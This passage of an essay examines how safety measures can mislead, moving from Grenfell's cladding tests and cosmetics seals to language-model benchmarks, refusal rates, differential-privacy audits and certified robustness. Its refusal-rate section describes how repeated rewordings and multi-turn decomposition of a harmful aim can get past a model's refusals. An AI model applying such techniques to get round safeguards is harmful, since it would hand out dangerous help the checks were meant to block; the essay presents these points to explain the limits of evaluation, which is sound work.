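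The government had much earlier evidence that Class 0 was a poor guide. Inside Housing's *Catastrophic fire test in 2002 meant government should have had no doubt* describes how fires climbed the outside of two tall blocks, Knowsley Heights on Merseyside in 1991 and Garnock Court in Scotland in 1999. Members of Parliament investigated and recommended that all cladding either be non-combustible or pass a large-scale test, in which a laboratory sets fire to a whole cladding system. They warned the government not to wait for a fire that killed people. The government then hired the Building Research Establishment, a testing and research body, to survey the country's buildings and run tests.

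The Inquiry found that aluminium panels with ordinary polyethylene cores "burned violently" in a 2001 test. Officials did not publish the result, find out how many buildings had such panels or warn the construction industry. People later told the responsible department many times that Class 0 was the wrong standard for external walls. The department was well aware of the risk by 2016, but Class 0 stayed in the guidance until after the fire. The Inquiry called the disaster the culmination of decades of failure by central government and others to look into the danger and act on what they knew.

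The government has since banned panels with these cores from the external walls of buildings of any height. For walls on buildings over 18 metres, it now requires at least the second-highest European class, A2. One of the tests that can count towards A2 involves grinding the material to powder, burning it in oxygen and measuring the heat, so aluminium cannot shield the core. The material must release less than 3 megajoules per kilogram, and polyethylene releases more than 40. Heat content is still a stand-in for the spread of fire up a wall, and the limit may exclude some walls that would have been safe, but it would be much harder to get a good result with a dangerous panel.

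### Dishonest manufacturers

The Inquiry also found that some manufacturers of building products had been dishonest. Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding* reports the Inquiry's findings on Kingspan, a maker of combustible plastic insulation. In 2005 a cladding system containing Kingspan's insulation passed a large-scale test. Kingspan knew the result applied only to that complete system, but it marketed the insulation as suitable for tall buildings in general and obtained certificates supporting this misleading claim from two private bodies.

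AAP, the Arconic subsidiary that made Grenfell Tower's panels, denies that it sold an unsafe product or misled anyone. In a statement in Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report*, it says that the panels were legal to sell in the UK and more than thirty other countries, and that its test reports were available to customers.

Dishonesty explains only part of the disaster, and the accepted tests were also flawed. Even if every manufacturer had been honest, a polyethylene panel could have done well in the two small tests, because the aluminium would have shielded the core. The government could learn this from its own large-scale test without relying on any manufacturer's word. But a better measure would not have stopped Kingspan, which based its misleading claim on a pass in the large-scale test that the MPs had wanted.

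The two faults make each other worse. When a measure is weak, a company that knows its product is dangerous can cite the result instead of forging one. Outsiders also find it harder to tell whether the company was lying or had believed the result like everyone else.

### Seals on personal-care products

Shampoos, sunscreens and baby lotions often carry seals that suggest they are free of harmful chemicals. In August 2026 researchers led by Johanna Rochester at the Million Marker Research Institute in California published a peer-reviewed analysis of 18 programmes that certify or screen such products, including the EU Ecolabel, COSMOS, MADE SAFE and the rating app Yuka. Ferrara reports in *I bollini di garanzia sui prodotti beauty non bastano* that 16 of them were designed to assess chemical hazards, and that none of these required laboratory analysis to find out what was in the product. Six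 covered contaminants but relied on documents to assess them. Some programmes asked for tests for named substances, but such tests cannot find any others.

When a product's ingredient list stands in for the protection promised, it can miss chemicals that manufacturers didn't add on purpose but that got in from raw materials, machinery or packaging. In a laboratory study, researchers tested 113 personal-care and cleaning products and found at least one undisclosed chemical in 98% of them, according to HealthDay's *Study Finds Undisclosed Chemicals in Most Personal Care Products* (2026). In 85%, at least one of these chemicals was a known or suspected hazard. Some products marketed as phthalate-free contained phthalates, a group of chemicals used to soften plastics.

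These figures may overstate the risk. As mindbodygreen's *Researchers Found 3X More Chemicals In Products Than Their Labels Listed* points out, the researchers did not account for dose or how much of a chemical the body would absorb, and they bought the products in 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting supplies. A trace of a hazardous chemical may do no harm. A laboratory analysis would therefore be a better stand-in for safety than a list of ingredients, but it would still not measure harm directly.

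The institute also has an interest in the matter. Million Marker's *Non-Profit Product Testing* describes how the company started the institute, and the company offers its own seal, which requires chemical testing. It has also published a list of approved products that it acknowledges relies only on labels. However, *Non-Adherence to Labeling Standards Can Misrepresent Safety of Ingredients in Cosmetic Cleansers*, a separate article in a dermatology journal, also found that third-party verification is often based on documents alone.

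The criticism does not apply to every seal. The American certifier NSF tests for contaminants, according to its *Personal Care Products and Cosmetics FAQs*. The Italian cosmetics industry association says that EU law requires a professional to assess each product's safety, including possible impurities, before it can go on sale. How far the other seals overstate protection depends on their wording. A check of the recipe can support "made without phthalates" but not "phthalate-free", which is a claim about what is in the bottle.

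### Benchmarks for language models

Certifiers of AI systems would probably rely heavily on benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to measure an ability or tendency of a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. For example, GSM8K uses school word problems to measure mathematical reasoning in several steps, and an answer scores if it exactly matches the right one.

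*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark makers connect their tasks to what they want to measure. The review began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the authors' claims.

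About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that experts use many different ones or have no clear one. Roughly 59% of all the benchmarks therefore had either a contested definition (0.782 × 0.478, or about 37%) or none (22%). Bean and colleagues also give the 47.8% elsewhere as a share of all benchmarks, which would put the total closer to 70%. One of their examples of a contested term is "harmlessness", the sort of word a buyer would expect to see on a safety certificate.

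The tasks often differed from real use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and over a quarter used only invented ones. Many used questions that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam designed to be taken without calculators. It uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score does not predict how it will do with larger numbers. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

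The figures are approximate. Two people separately reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also assessed what the papers said, which is a stand-in for the quality of the benchmarks, because a benchmark may measure the right thing even if its paper doesn't argue that it does.

Readers can also easily infer too much about safety from the review. Only about 8% of the benchmarks it covered concerned alignment, which is roughly whether a model behaves as people want it to, although Quinn, in *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks*, describes all of them as AI safety benchmarks. The review also left out tests that companies had released without peer review. A certifier might well use those tests, which could be better or worse than the published ones.

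### What a refusal rate measures

Suppose a developer sends its model a fixed list of 1,000 harmful requests, such as asking for help with fraud or weapons. The model refuses 980 of them, so the developer reports a refusal rate of 98%. This is evidence that the model usually refuses requests like these when someone makes them directly, and a rate of only 40% would be worrying.

However, people who want protection care about the harm that the model's answers do. For each kind of request, that harm is roughly the product of three quantities:

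number of requests people make × chance of a usable answer × harm that the answer adds

The total harm is the sum over all kinds of request, but a refusal rate measures only how often the model refuses, averaged over a list that somebody chose. Developers usually don't know how much harm an answer would add. It may be close to zero if the same answer is in any library, or enormous if the answer is the missing step in making a weapon. The list may also leave out the most dangerous requests. Even if it includes them, how much a clean score shows about a very rare harm depends on how many of them are on the list.

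A determined user can also be more likely to get a usable answer than a test result suggests. If a model refuses a request 98% of the time, and each new wording is an independent try, someone who tries 50 wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher, but it is unlikely to be the 2% chance for a single try. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) reviews evidence that people can spread a harmful aim over several innocent-looking messages and use the refusals as hints. A model can therefore look safe in tests of single messages and fail in a long conversation. The paper is a perspective piece with no measurements of its own, and it does not estimate how often this happens.

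Developers who aim for a high refusal rate can train a model to refuse everything that resembles the requests on the list, but this may do little to stop requests that pursue the same aims in different words. A model that refused every request would score 100% and be useless, and its users would presumably switch to another. A developer can guard against this by also measuring how often the model refuses harmless requests and by keeping part of the list secret. Both make the refusal rate harder to inflate, but neither provides the missing information about harm.

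### Whether imperfect measures still rank systems usefully

Much of this matters less when people only need to know which of two systems is better, as is often the case for a developer choosing between two versions. A thermometer that reads five degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer, and a benchmark that measures harm poorly could still rank models correctly. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be generally valid for school mathematics, though their criticisms of it include the lack of an analysis of the models' errors.

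A ranking by test score is reliable only if the systems differ little in other things that affect the score. The heat test behind Class 0 was officially a comparative measure, and it may well have ranked plain boards sensibly. Aluminium facing upset the ranking because it improved a panel's score without removing the fuel. Training can distort a benchmark's ranking in the same way. Models have done markedly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the original questions had got into their training data. If this happened to some models more than others, the ranking partly reflects how much each model had trained on the questions.

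A refusal rate can even rank the more harmful model as safer. Suppose the list of 1,000 requests has 990 for minor frauds and 10 for weapons, and that answering a fraud request does 1 unit of harm while answering a weapons request does 1,000. Model A answers only 20 of the fraud requests, so it refuses 98% and does 20 units of harm. Model B answers only the 10 weapons requests, so it refuses 99% but does 10,000 units of harm. The example is extreme, but the ranking can be wrong whenever one model has a few severe failures and the other has a slightly larger number of minor ones. Reporting the results separately for each kind of request would expose the problem.

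Researchers can check whether a benchmark ranks models correctly by seeing whether other tests of the same thing produce the same order, and whether the order holds in more realistic conditions. In the review, 35% of papers compared the benchmark with similar ones and 31% with a more realistic setting. Few used statistics, so many of the smaller gaps between models could also be due to chance. The defence is therefore sound for some benchmarks, but for most, nobody has published the evidence to support it.

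A safety certificate is supposed to show that a product is safe enough. Ranking products correctly does not establish this, because even the best of ten products may not be safe enough. Approved Document B correctly described Class 0 as the highest national class for lining materials, but this did not indicate whether Class 0 was good enough for the outside of a tower.

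## Guarantees proved for a system other than the one in use

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, while a fire test or a benchmark covers only the cases somebody tried. People therefore reasonably trust a proof more than a test result, but a proof applies only to the system it describes. If engineers build something slightly different, the model condition fails, and the product can lack the protection even though the mathematics is correct.

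It failed for years in differential privacy, the standard method of limiting what a machine learning model reveals about the people in its training data. Developers usually publish these guarantees without an assessor, but readers trust the proof much as they would an assessor's signature.

### What differential privacy limits

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' records and releases it. Someone who studies the model may be able to tell whether a particular patient's record was in the training data, and in bad cases may recover part of the record. Differential privacy limits this by requiring the training procedure to give nearly the same results with or without any one record.

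Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the version that most developers use. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number δ allows for rare exceptions and should be smaller than one divided by the number of records. The number ε limits how much an observer can learn from the model about whether a particular record was in the data. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 1 that Anna's record was there. If we ignore δ, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. With ε at 0, the observer learns nothing. With ε at 1, the odds can rise to about 2.7 to 1, so the observer can become 73% sure that Anna's record was in the data. With ε at 3.46, they can rise to about 32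 to 1, or 97%.

Because ε is an exponent, small differences in its value can have large effects in practice. The limit is also meant to hold against an observer who has other information, or even controls the rest of the training data. Abadi and colleagues wanted this protection because developers sometimes collect data from many strangers, some of whom may be hostile.

### Training with noise and random batches

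In ordinary training, a computer takes a small batch of records and calculates a gradient for each one. A gradient is a list of adjustments to the model that would reduce its error on that record. The computer averages the gradients, adjusts the model accordingly and moves on to the next batch. An epoch is one full pass through the data.

The private version, DP-SGD, adds two steps. It first clips the gradients, shrinking any longer than a fixed length C, so that no single record can change the model very much. It then adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ times C, to the sum of the clipped gradients. A larger σ hides each record better but usually makes the model less accurate.

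Choosing the batches at random gives further protection, because an observer does not know which adjustments Anna's record could have affected. The proof by Abadi and colleagues relies on Poisson sampling, in which the computer decides separately whether to include each record in each batch. With 10,000 records and an average batch of 100, each record has a 1% chance of being in any given batch. Over 100 batches, Anna's record has a 37% chance of never being used (0.99¹⁰⁰). Because her record may be left out, each step reveals less about her, and the privacy loss falls roughly in proportion to the sampling probability. Independent choices also simplify the mathematics, because the privacy loss can be calculated for each step separately and then combined.

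A developer who counts on this extra protection can add less noise for the same stated ε and get a more accurate model. The guarantee therefore depends on the random choice of batches, and changing how they are chosen may change ε.

### Why developers shuffled the data instead

Poisson sampling is slow when the data do not fit in memory, because it requires quick access to any record at any time. It also produces batches of different sizes, but some AI chips accept only inputs of a fixed size, and some software has to recompile whenever the size changes. Ordinary training avoids both problems by shuffling the records once per epoch and cutting the shuffled list into equal batches. Most developers of private models did the same because they were adding noise to training software that already worked this way.

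Abadi and colleagues disclosed that in practice they permuted the data and cut it into groups, but assumed independent picking "for ease of analysis." Later developers did the same, shuffling the data but reporting the ε that Poisson sampling would have given.

Some researchers checked how the substitution affected accuracy. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) describes retraining models with correct Poisson sampling and finding about the same accuracy as with shuffling, but this result was not evidence about privacy. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, called the reporting habit "common, though inaccurate". The habit continued, perhaps because nobody had shown how large the error was.

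*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that shuffling can give much weaker privacy than Poisson sampling with the same amount of noise. In a simplified version of DP-SGD run for one epoch of 10,000 batches, with σ at 0.5 and δ at one in a million, ε was below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Processing the records in a fixed order gave about 11.00, so in this case shuffling added almost nothing to the protection from the noise. In terms of odds, the limit was a factor of about 7 with Poisson sampling and about 60,000 with shuffling.

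Equal batches are part of the reason. Suppose that Anna's record adds 1 to the total of its batch and everyone else's subtracts 1. With equal batches of 100, every batch without Anna's record totals −100 before noise is added, and the one with her record totals −98. If a blank record took her place, that batch would total −99. The observer knows exactly what the other batches should total before noise, which makes Anna's batch easier to find. With Poisson sampling, the presence of Anna's record in a batch does not affect which other records are there, so the observer cannot use them to locate hers.

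Chua and colleagues also proved that shuffling gives a stronger guarantee (a smaller δ) than Poisson sampling when ε is large enough. Developers therefore cannot correct the old figures by multiplying them all by the same safety factor.

### Auditing the shuffled system

Chua and colleagues had proved their result for a simplified procedure and a specially chosen dataset, so real training might leak less. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a privacy audit, an experiment in which researchers attack a system and use their success rate to calculate how much it leaks.

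The audit is a guessing game between an adversary and a challenger. The adversary picks a target record. The challenger makes two datasets from a set of other records, adding the target to one and a blank record, whose gradient is always zero, to the other. The challenger then picks one dataset at random, trains on it with shuffled batches, and shows the adversary the noisy adjustments from every step. The adversary guesses whether the dataset included the target.

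To guess well, the adversary calculates how much more likely these adjustments would be if the target had been in the data than if it had not. The target could have been in any batch, so the adversary has to add up those possibilities. If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the adversary guesses that the target was present.

After many games, the auditors count two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is how often the adversary says "present" when the target was absent, and the false negative rate is how often the adversary misses it. Because luck affects both counts, the auditors replace each rate with an upper confidence limit, a value that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. If a and b are the upper limits for false positives and false negatives, the measured ε is the largest of

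ln((1 − a − δ) / b), ln((1 − b − δ) / a) and 0

This follows from rearranging the definition of differential privacy. A guarantee of ε means that an adversary's detection rate cannot be much more than e^ε times its false alarm rate. Suppose that a is 1% and b is 70%. The adversary then detects at least 30% of targets, which is 30 times the false alarm rate. The measured ε is ln(30), or about 3.4, so a stated ε of 1 cannot be right.

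An audit gives only a lower bound on the true ε. If that bound is above the stated ε, the guarantee is false, apart from a small risk of statistical error. If it is below, the guarantee may be true, or the adversary may have missed a better attack.

Annamalai and colleagues let every adversary see the model after each step and choose the target's gradient. The weakest adversary could do nothing more. A "partially informed" adversary could also choose one gradient in each of the other batches, which it pointed in the opposite direction to the target's so that the target's batch stood out. The strongest could choose every gradient in the dataset.

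In the main experiments, the auditors trained small models on 10,000 records and set the noise so that ε would have been 1.0 with Poisson sampling. For a model that distinguished pictures of T-shirts from trousers, the partially informed adversary measured an ε of 3.46 with batches of 100. The observer's odds could therefore shift by a factor of at least 32, whereas the stated guarantee allowed a factor of at most 2.7. A model trained on shopping records gave almost the same ε, 3.42.

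With batches of 1,000, the measured ε for the clothing pictures was 0.96, just below the stated value. This does not show that the larger batches were safe. The auditors think the ordinary gradients in a large batch made their measurements noisier, and that many more runs might have revealed a larger leak.

They also took 101 combinations of noise, batch count and epochs from two papers on leading private models, one on image classifiers and one on language models. They ran a simplified procedure with these settings, rather than retraining the models, and attacked it ten million times per combination with the strongest adversary. For about two-thirds of the combinations, the measured leakage was substantially higher than the reported Poisson figure. The largest gap was for a language model with a stated ε of 3.00 and a measured one of 12.73, a factor of 4.25. The smallest gap they list was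 2%, for an image classifier.

When a dataset is very large, software may shuffle only the records in a small buffer, or make the batches first and then shuffle the batches, instead of shuffling all the records. With a stated ε of 0.1, the audit measured 0.29 for a buffer of a tenth of the data and 1.00 for batches made before shuffling. The second figure is ten times the stated value, but at an ε this small, that raises the limit on how much the odds can change only from a factor of 1.1 to 2.7. The audit found no violation with full shuffling, which measured 0.09. In a search of public code for non-private training, the auditors found 290 files that made the batches first, against about 10,800 that shuffled first.

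The auditors chose the guessing threshold that gave the highest ε in each experiment. This is standard practice, but it makes the confidence limits on ε slightly too high. This might explain some of the smallest gaps, but hardly a jump from 1.0 to 3.46.

### How much the strong adversary matters

Readers can easily exaggerate what these numbers mean for the people in the data. The largest gaps appeared with small batches and with adversaries who could watch every step of training and plant gradients in it. Most attackers see only the finished model, and many can only send it questions. With the weakest adversary, who still had far more access than a member of the public, the measured ε stayed below the stated ε in every setting the auditors tried. A developer could fairly say that nobody has shown that these models exposed anyone.

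Annamalai and colleagues reply that a differential privacy guarantee must hold in the worst case and for every batch size. Covering the worst case is the reason for having a proof. A developer who wanted to know only how well a model resists today's ordinary attackers could run those attacks and report the result. A developer who publishes an ε is making a stronger claim, and readers are entitled to rely on it.

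The reply seems right about whether the guarantees were overstated. The published ε described protection against the strongest adversary, and for many settings it was wrong, but people probably lost much less privacy in practice than the change in ε suggests. However, some developers train a model jointly across many people's devices, and a participant may well see intermediate versions of the model. The worst case is less remote for these developers than for a company that trains in its own data centre.

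Most audits before this one had also assumed Poisson sampling. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes an audit that could catch several kinds of coding error, but warns that the audit would probably miss a biased method of choosing batches. Annamalai and colleagues took their weakest adversary from that audit. It had been very effective against Poisson sampling but failed to detect the problem with shuffling.

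### Errors in the code

A programming error can also mean that a proof describes the wrong system. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited the published code for a new training method. The method recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy and had a stated ε of 0.21, about thirty times better than earlier methods.

The auditors took one image of a digit, gave it the wrong label and added a small checkerboard pattern to make it distinctive. They trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without it. They guessed that a model had been trained with the image if its error on that image was below a threshold. They made this guess for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. After allowing for chance, they were nearly certain that ε was above 2.79.

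The error arose because the program had already divided each gradient by the number of records in the batch before clipping it, but the code that set the noise divided by that number again. With batches of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The method's inventors accepted the finding and began correcting the noise.

This attack needed a much less powerful adversary than the attack on shuffling. The adversary planted one image and saw only the finished model's error on it. The auditors calculated that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the stated guarantee with 99% confidence.

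A coding error is closer to non-conformity than to overstatement, because the program does not carry out the method that its inventors proved private. Shuffling was different because the profession knew about it and accepted it. Developers had reasons for shuffling and kept doing it after the warnings, whereas nobody defends a coding error once it is found.

Both faults are hard to notice in normal use. Most programming errors make a model train badly, but a privacy error often makes it train better, as McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) point out in *JAX-Privacy*, a description of Google's software library for private training. Too little noise raises accuracy, which gives a developer little reason to look for a fault. They also write that replacing Poisson sampling with shuffling "invalidates the privacy guarantee", although researchers commonly accept this substitution.

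Such errors are still common. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, checked 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the result of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs in one record, but substitutes the recorded results. Anything that should depend only on those results must be the same in both runs, so any difference reveals a leak and where it occurs. The tool also compares how much one record can change a calculation with the limit the programmer declared. Such a check would have caught the mistake about averages without training thousands of models.

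### Audits that find almost nothing

Proofs can also overstate the leak, because ε is an upper limit and the true figure may be much lower. Many developers hope it is, since strong guarantees make models less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) notes that private models have needed an ε of about 8 to classify more than 80% of a standard set of small images correctly. An ε of 8 limits the change in the odds to a factor of about 3,000, which is hardly any protection if the worst case is realistic. For standard DP-SGD, however, audits under a range of conditions have measured values within about 30% of the proven ε, so the true figure is unlikely to be much lower.

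Modi and colleagues therefore changed the training method to filter out unusual records during training. Each record's score depends on other records only through the privately trained model. They proved that training with this filter keeps the same ε as ordinary DP-SGD with Poisson sampling. When they attacked the filtered models with a wide range of known audits that plant an input and examine the final model, the measured ε was about 0. The filter reduced accuracy very little.

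This could mean that the filtered models leak much less than the proof allows, or that the audits fail because they plant unusual records, which the filter removes, and a different attack would succeed. Modi and colleagues say they cannot rule out the second explanation. They designed some attacks specifically against their own filter, which makes the result more convincing, but they may not be the best people to break a defence they built.

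An audit result near 0 is therefore a poor substitute for a proof. Its confidence level covers the chance that the auditors were unlucky with the attack they tried, but not the attacks they did not try. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, seems to claim too much when it says that users can be assured, at some level of confidence, that a guarantee holds if an audit fails to refute it. McKenna and colleagues are more careful and treat a low result as evidence for privacy but not as proof of it.

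### Making the proof match the system

The obvious remedy is to use the sampling that the proof assumes. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) presents a practical way to do this with very large datasets, and Google used a version of it to train a language model with a billion parameters. According to the report on that model, *VaultGemma* (2025), the software draws each batch by Poisson sampling, then adds blank records if the batch is too small or trims it if it is too large. The calculation of ε accounts for the trimming. Blank records made up less than 2% of each batch, and the data arrived about as fast as in ordinary training, so the old argument that Poisson sampling is too inefficient looks weak at that scale.

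VaultGemma's stated guarantee is an ε of at most 2.0 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The guarantee is correct for a sequence, but most people would want one for a person, and someone whose details appear in several sequences has less protection. The limit for k sequences is generally k times ε, and a document could enter VaultGemma's training data up to seven times. For seven copies of a one-sequence document, the limit would be 14, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of more than a million. The true leak is probably far smaller. Google's researchers tried to make the model complete about a million passages from its training data and detected no memorised text, although they had detected some in every earlier model in the family. The report explains that the guarantee covers each repeated sequence separately, but someone who hears only that the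 model is "differentially private" would not know this.

Another remedy is to find a procedure that is easy to both run and analyse. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) proposed putting each record in one randomly chosen batch per epoch, without keeping the batches the same size. This is almost as simple as shuffling, and under practical conditions it protects privacy about as well as Poisson sampling, or better.

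van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, derived simple formulas for the same procedure. In one of their examples, a developer goes once through 11.4 million records in 1.14 million batches, with σ at 1. Any adversary's false positive and false negative rates must then add up to at least 0.99, and pure guessing would give 1. They also explain that their argument does not work for ordinary shuffling, which is still what most deployed systems use. Nobody has yet found an equally tight proof for it.

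Correct sampling does not protect a model trained with too little noise. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) proves that below a certain noise level, both shuffling and Poisson sampling fail against the worst-case adversary, and that their limits differ only by a constant factor. Above that level, the choice of sampling method can still make the large differences that Chua and colleagues found.

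### Certified robustness of image classifiers

Researchers also use proofs to protect image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "stop sign" to a picture. An attacker can often change the label by altering the picture so slightly that a person would not notice. For years, researchers built defences against particular attacks, and others soon found new attacks that defeated them. Certified robustness is meant to end this cycle. A certificate gives a distance r for a particular picture and guarantees that no change smaller than r will alter the label, whatever method the attacker uses.

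One way to calculate r is to follow the possible changes through the network. If every pixel stays within a small range, each number the network calculates from the pixels also stays within some range, which the verifier works out layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the current label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change can alter the result. This method is slow for large networks, and the ranges often become too wide to prove anything.

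Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. The program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and lets the network label them all. The most common label wins. If p is a cautious estimate of the winner's share of the votes and q is a cautious estimate of the runner-up's, then

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ at 0.5, p at 90% and q at 10%, r is about 0.64. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one colour value by 0.64 without affecting the label. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the same distance allows a change of only about 1% in each value.

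The certificate applies to the whole voting procedure, not to the network inside it. If a company certified the vote but then ran the network only once per picture to save time, it would have no guarantee. The developers who shuffled their data made the same kind of substitution.

### Rounding

Even when a company follows the certified procedure faithfully, the proof may not hold for the program it runs, because the proof usually assumes exact arithmetic. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, when the exact answer is 1. If a classifier labels a picture "stop sign" only when this result is above zero, a proof in exact arithmetic would certify that label, but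 the program would give a different one.

Few networks would contain such a calculation by accident. Rounding errors are normally tiny compared with the scores, and they matter mainly at the edge of the certified distance. If the true distance to another label is 0.6400000 and the verifier calculates 0.6400001, a picture within the certified distance may get a different label. An attacker who understood the rounding could search for such a picture. A dishonest supplier could also build a network with large numbers that cancel out, so that it passed verification but misbehaved in use.

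A verifier can prevent this by always rounding the lower end of each range down and the upper end up. Rounding errors can then only make the certified distance smaller. The verifier must also allow for the order in which the customer's computer does its arithmetic. In the example above, a computer that subtracted first and then added 1 would have got the right answer.

Noise raises a similar problem. The proofs for randomised smoothing and differential privacy usually assume noise from a perfect bell curve, but a computer can produce only a finite number of noise values. Adding these values to 10 may give a slightly different set of possible results from adding them to 11. A result that belongs to only one set reveals the original number, whatever the stated ε. Cebere and colleagues include rounding flaws among the known ways differentially private software loses its guarantee.

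### Correct certificates for wrong labels

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that users would be likely to expect too much even if the arithmetic were sound and the company ran exactly what it certified. The value r is the distance to the nearest picture with a different label. Researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest successful attack, which is inaccurate because the current label may be wrong.

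An attacker may have altered the picture before the program saw it. If the program mislabels the altered picture, and that picture is far enough from any the program would label differently, it still gets a certificate, which then guarantees that small changes will not restore the correct label. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that assigns the same label to everything, which would earn a certificate for every picture and be useless.

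The usual distances also cover only some kinds of change. Turning a picture by a few degrees or shifting it sideways changes many pixels by a large amount, so the result generally falls outside r even though a person would hardly notice the difference. The certificate does not cover attackers who plant a hidden weakness during training or steal the model. It can even help attackers, who learn from r which nearby pictures are not worth trying. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

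They accept that if an attacker is limited to changes smaller than r, the label will not change. That is useful protection for someone who starts with an unaltered, correctly labelled picture. They object to the word "certified" because it may persuade a company that it needs no other defences. A customer who buys a "certifiably robust" classifier could easily make that mistake, though a specialist who knows the definition has no reason to.

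## How much a test without failures can show

Most certificates are based on tests that found no failures, which is weaker evidence than a proof. That result is reassuring only if the assessors would probably have found any serious weakness, a requirement called the search condition. Whether they would have found one depends partly on how they searched, since a skilled attacker may find what thousands of routine prompts miss. It also depends on how many cases they tried, and the effect of that number can mostly be calculated.

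### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of all cases, and testers choose n cases at random, each independently of the others. The system passes any one case with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A language model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance (0.999³¹³) of giving no harmful answers to the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this the probability of false certification. It is still 59% for the 520 prompts in AdvBench, another popular benchmark. Testers would need 2,995 prompts to get it below 5%, but the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

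Testers don't know p, so they usually look for the largest p that would still give a 5% chance of a test without failures. To find it, they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is about 0.57%, or one in 174. For 2,100 prompts, the limit is about 0.14%, or one in 701.

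The rule became well known in medicine through a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a surgical injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. Some surgeons had already called such an operation the method of choice.

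The limit also covers only failures that somebody would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers who report "zero events" looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the program that grades a model's answers misses half of the harmful ones, the limit for 520 prompts doubles to about 1.1%.

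### What people believed before the test

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of showing no failures. This is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below the limit. To work out that probability, people also need an opinion about the system from before the test.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much this matters with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An old contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors have given a new agent to 167 patients without a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on its risk at 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old agent, although few doctors would have expected the new one to be that bad.

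Winkler and colleagues instead start from the belief that the new agent is on average as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk is less than five times the old one's. After 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate of the risk falls from 0.15% to 0.022%, and they are 95% sure it is below 0.11%.

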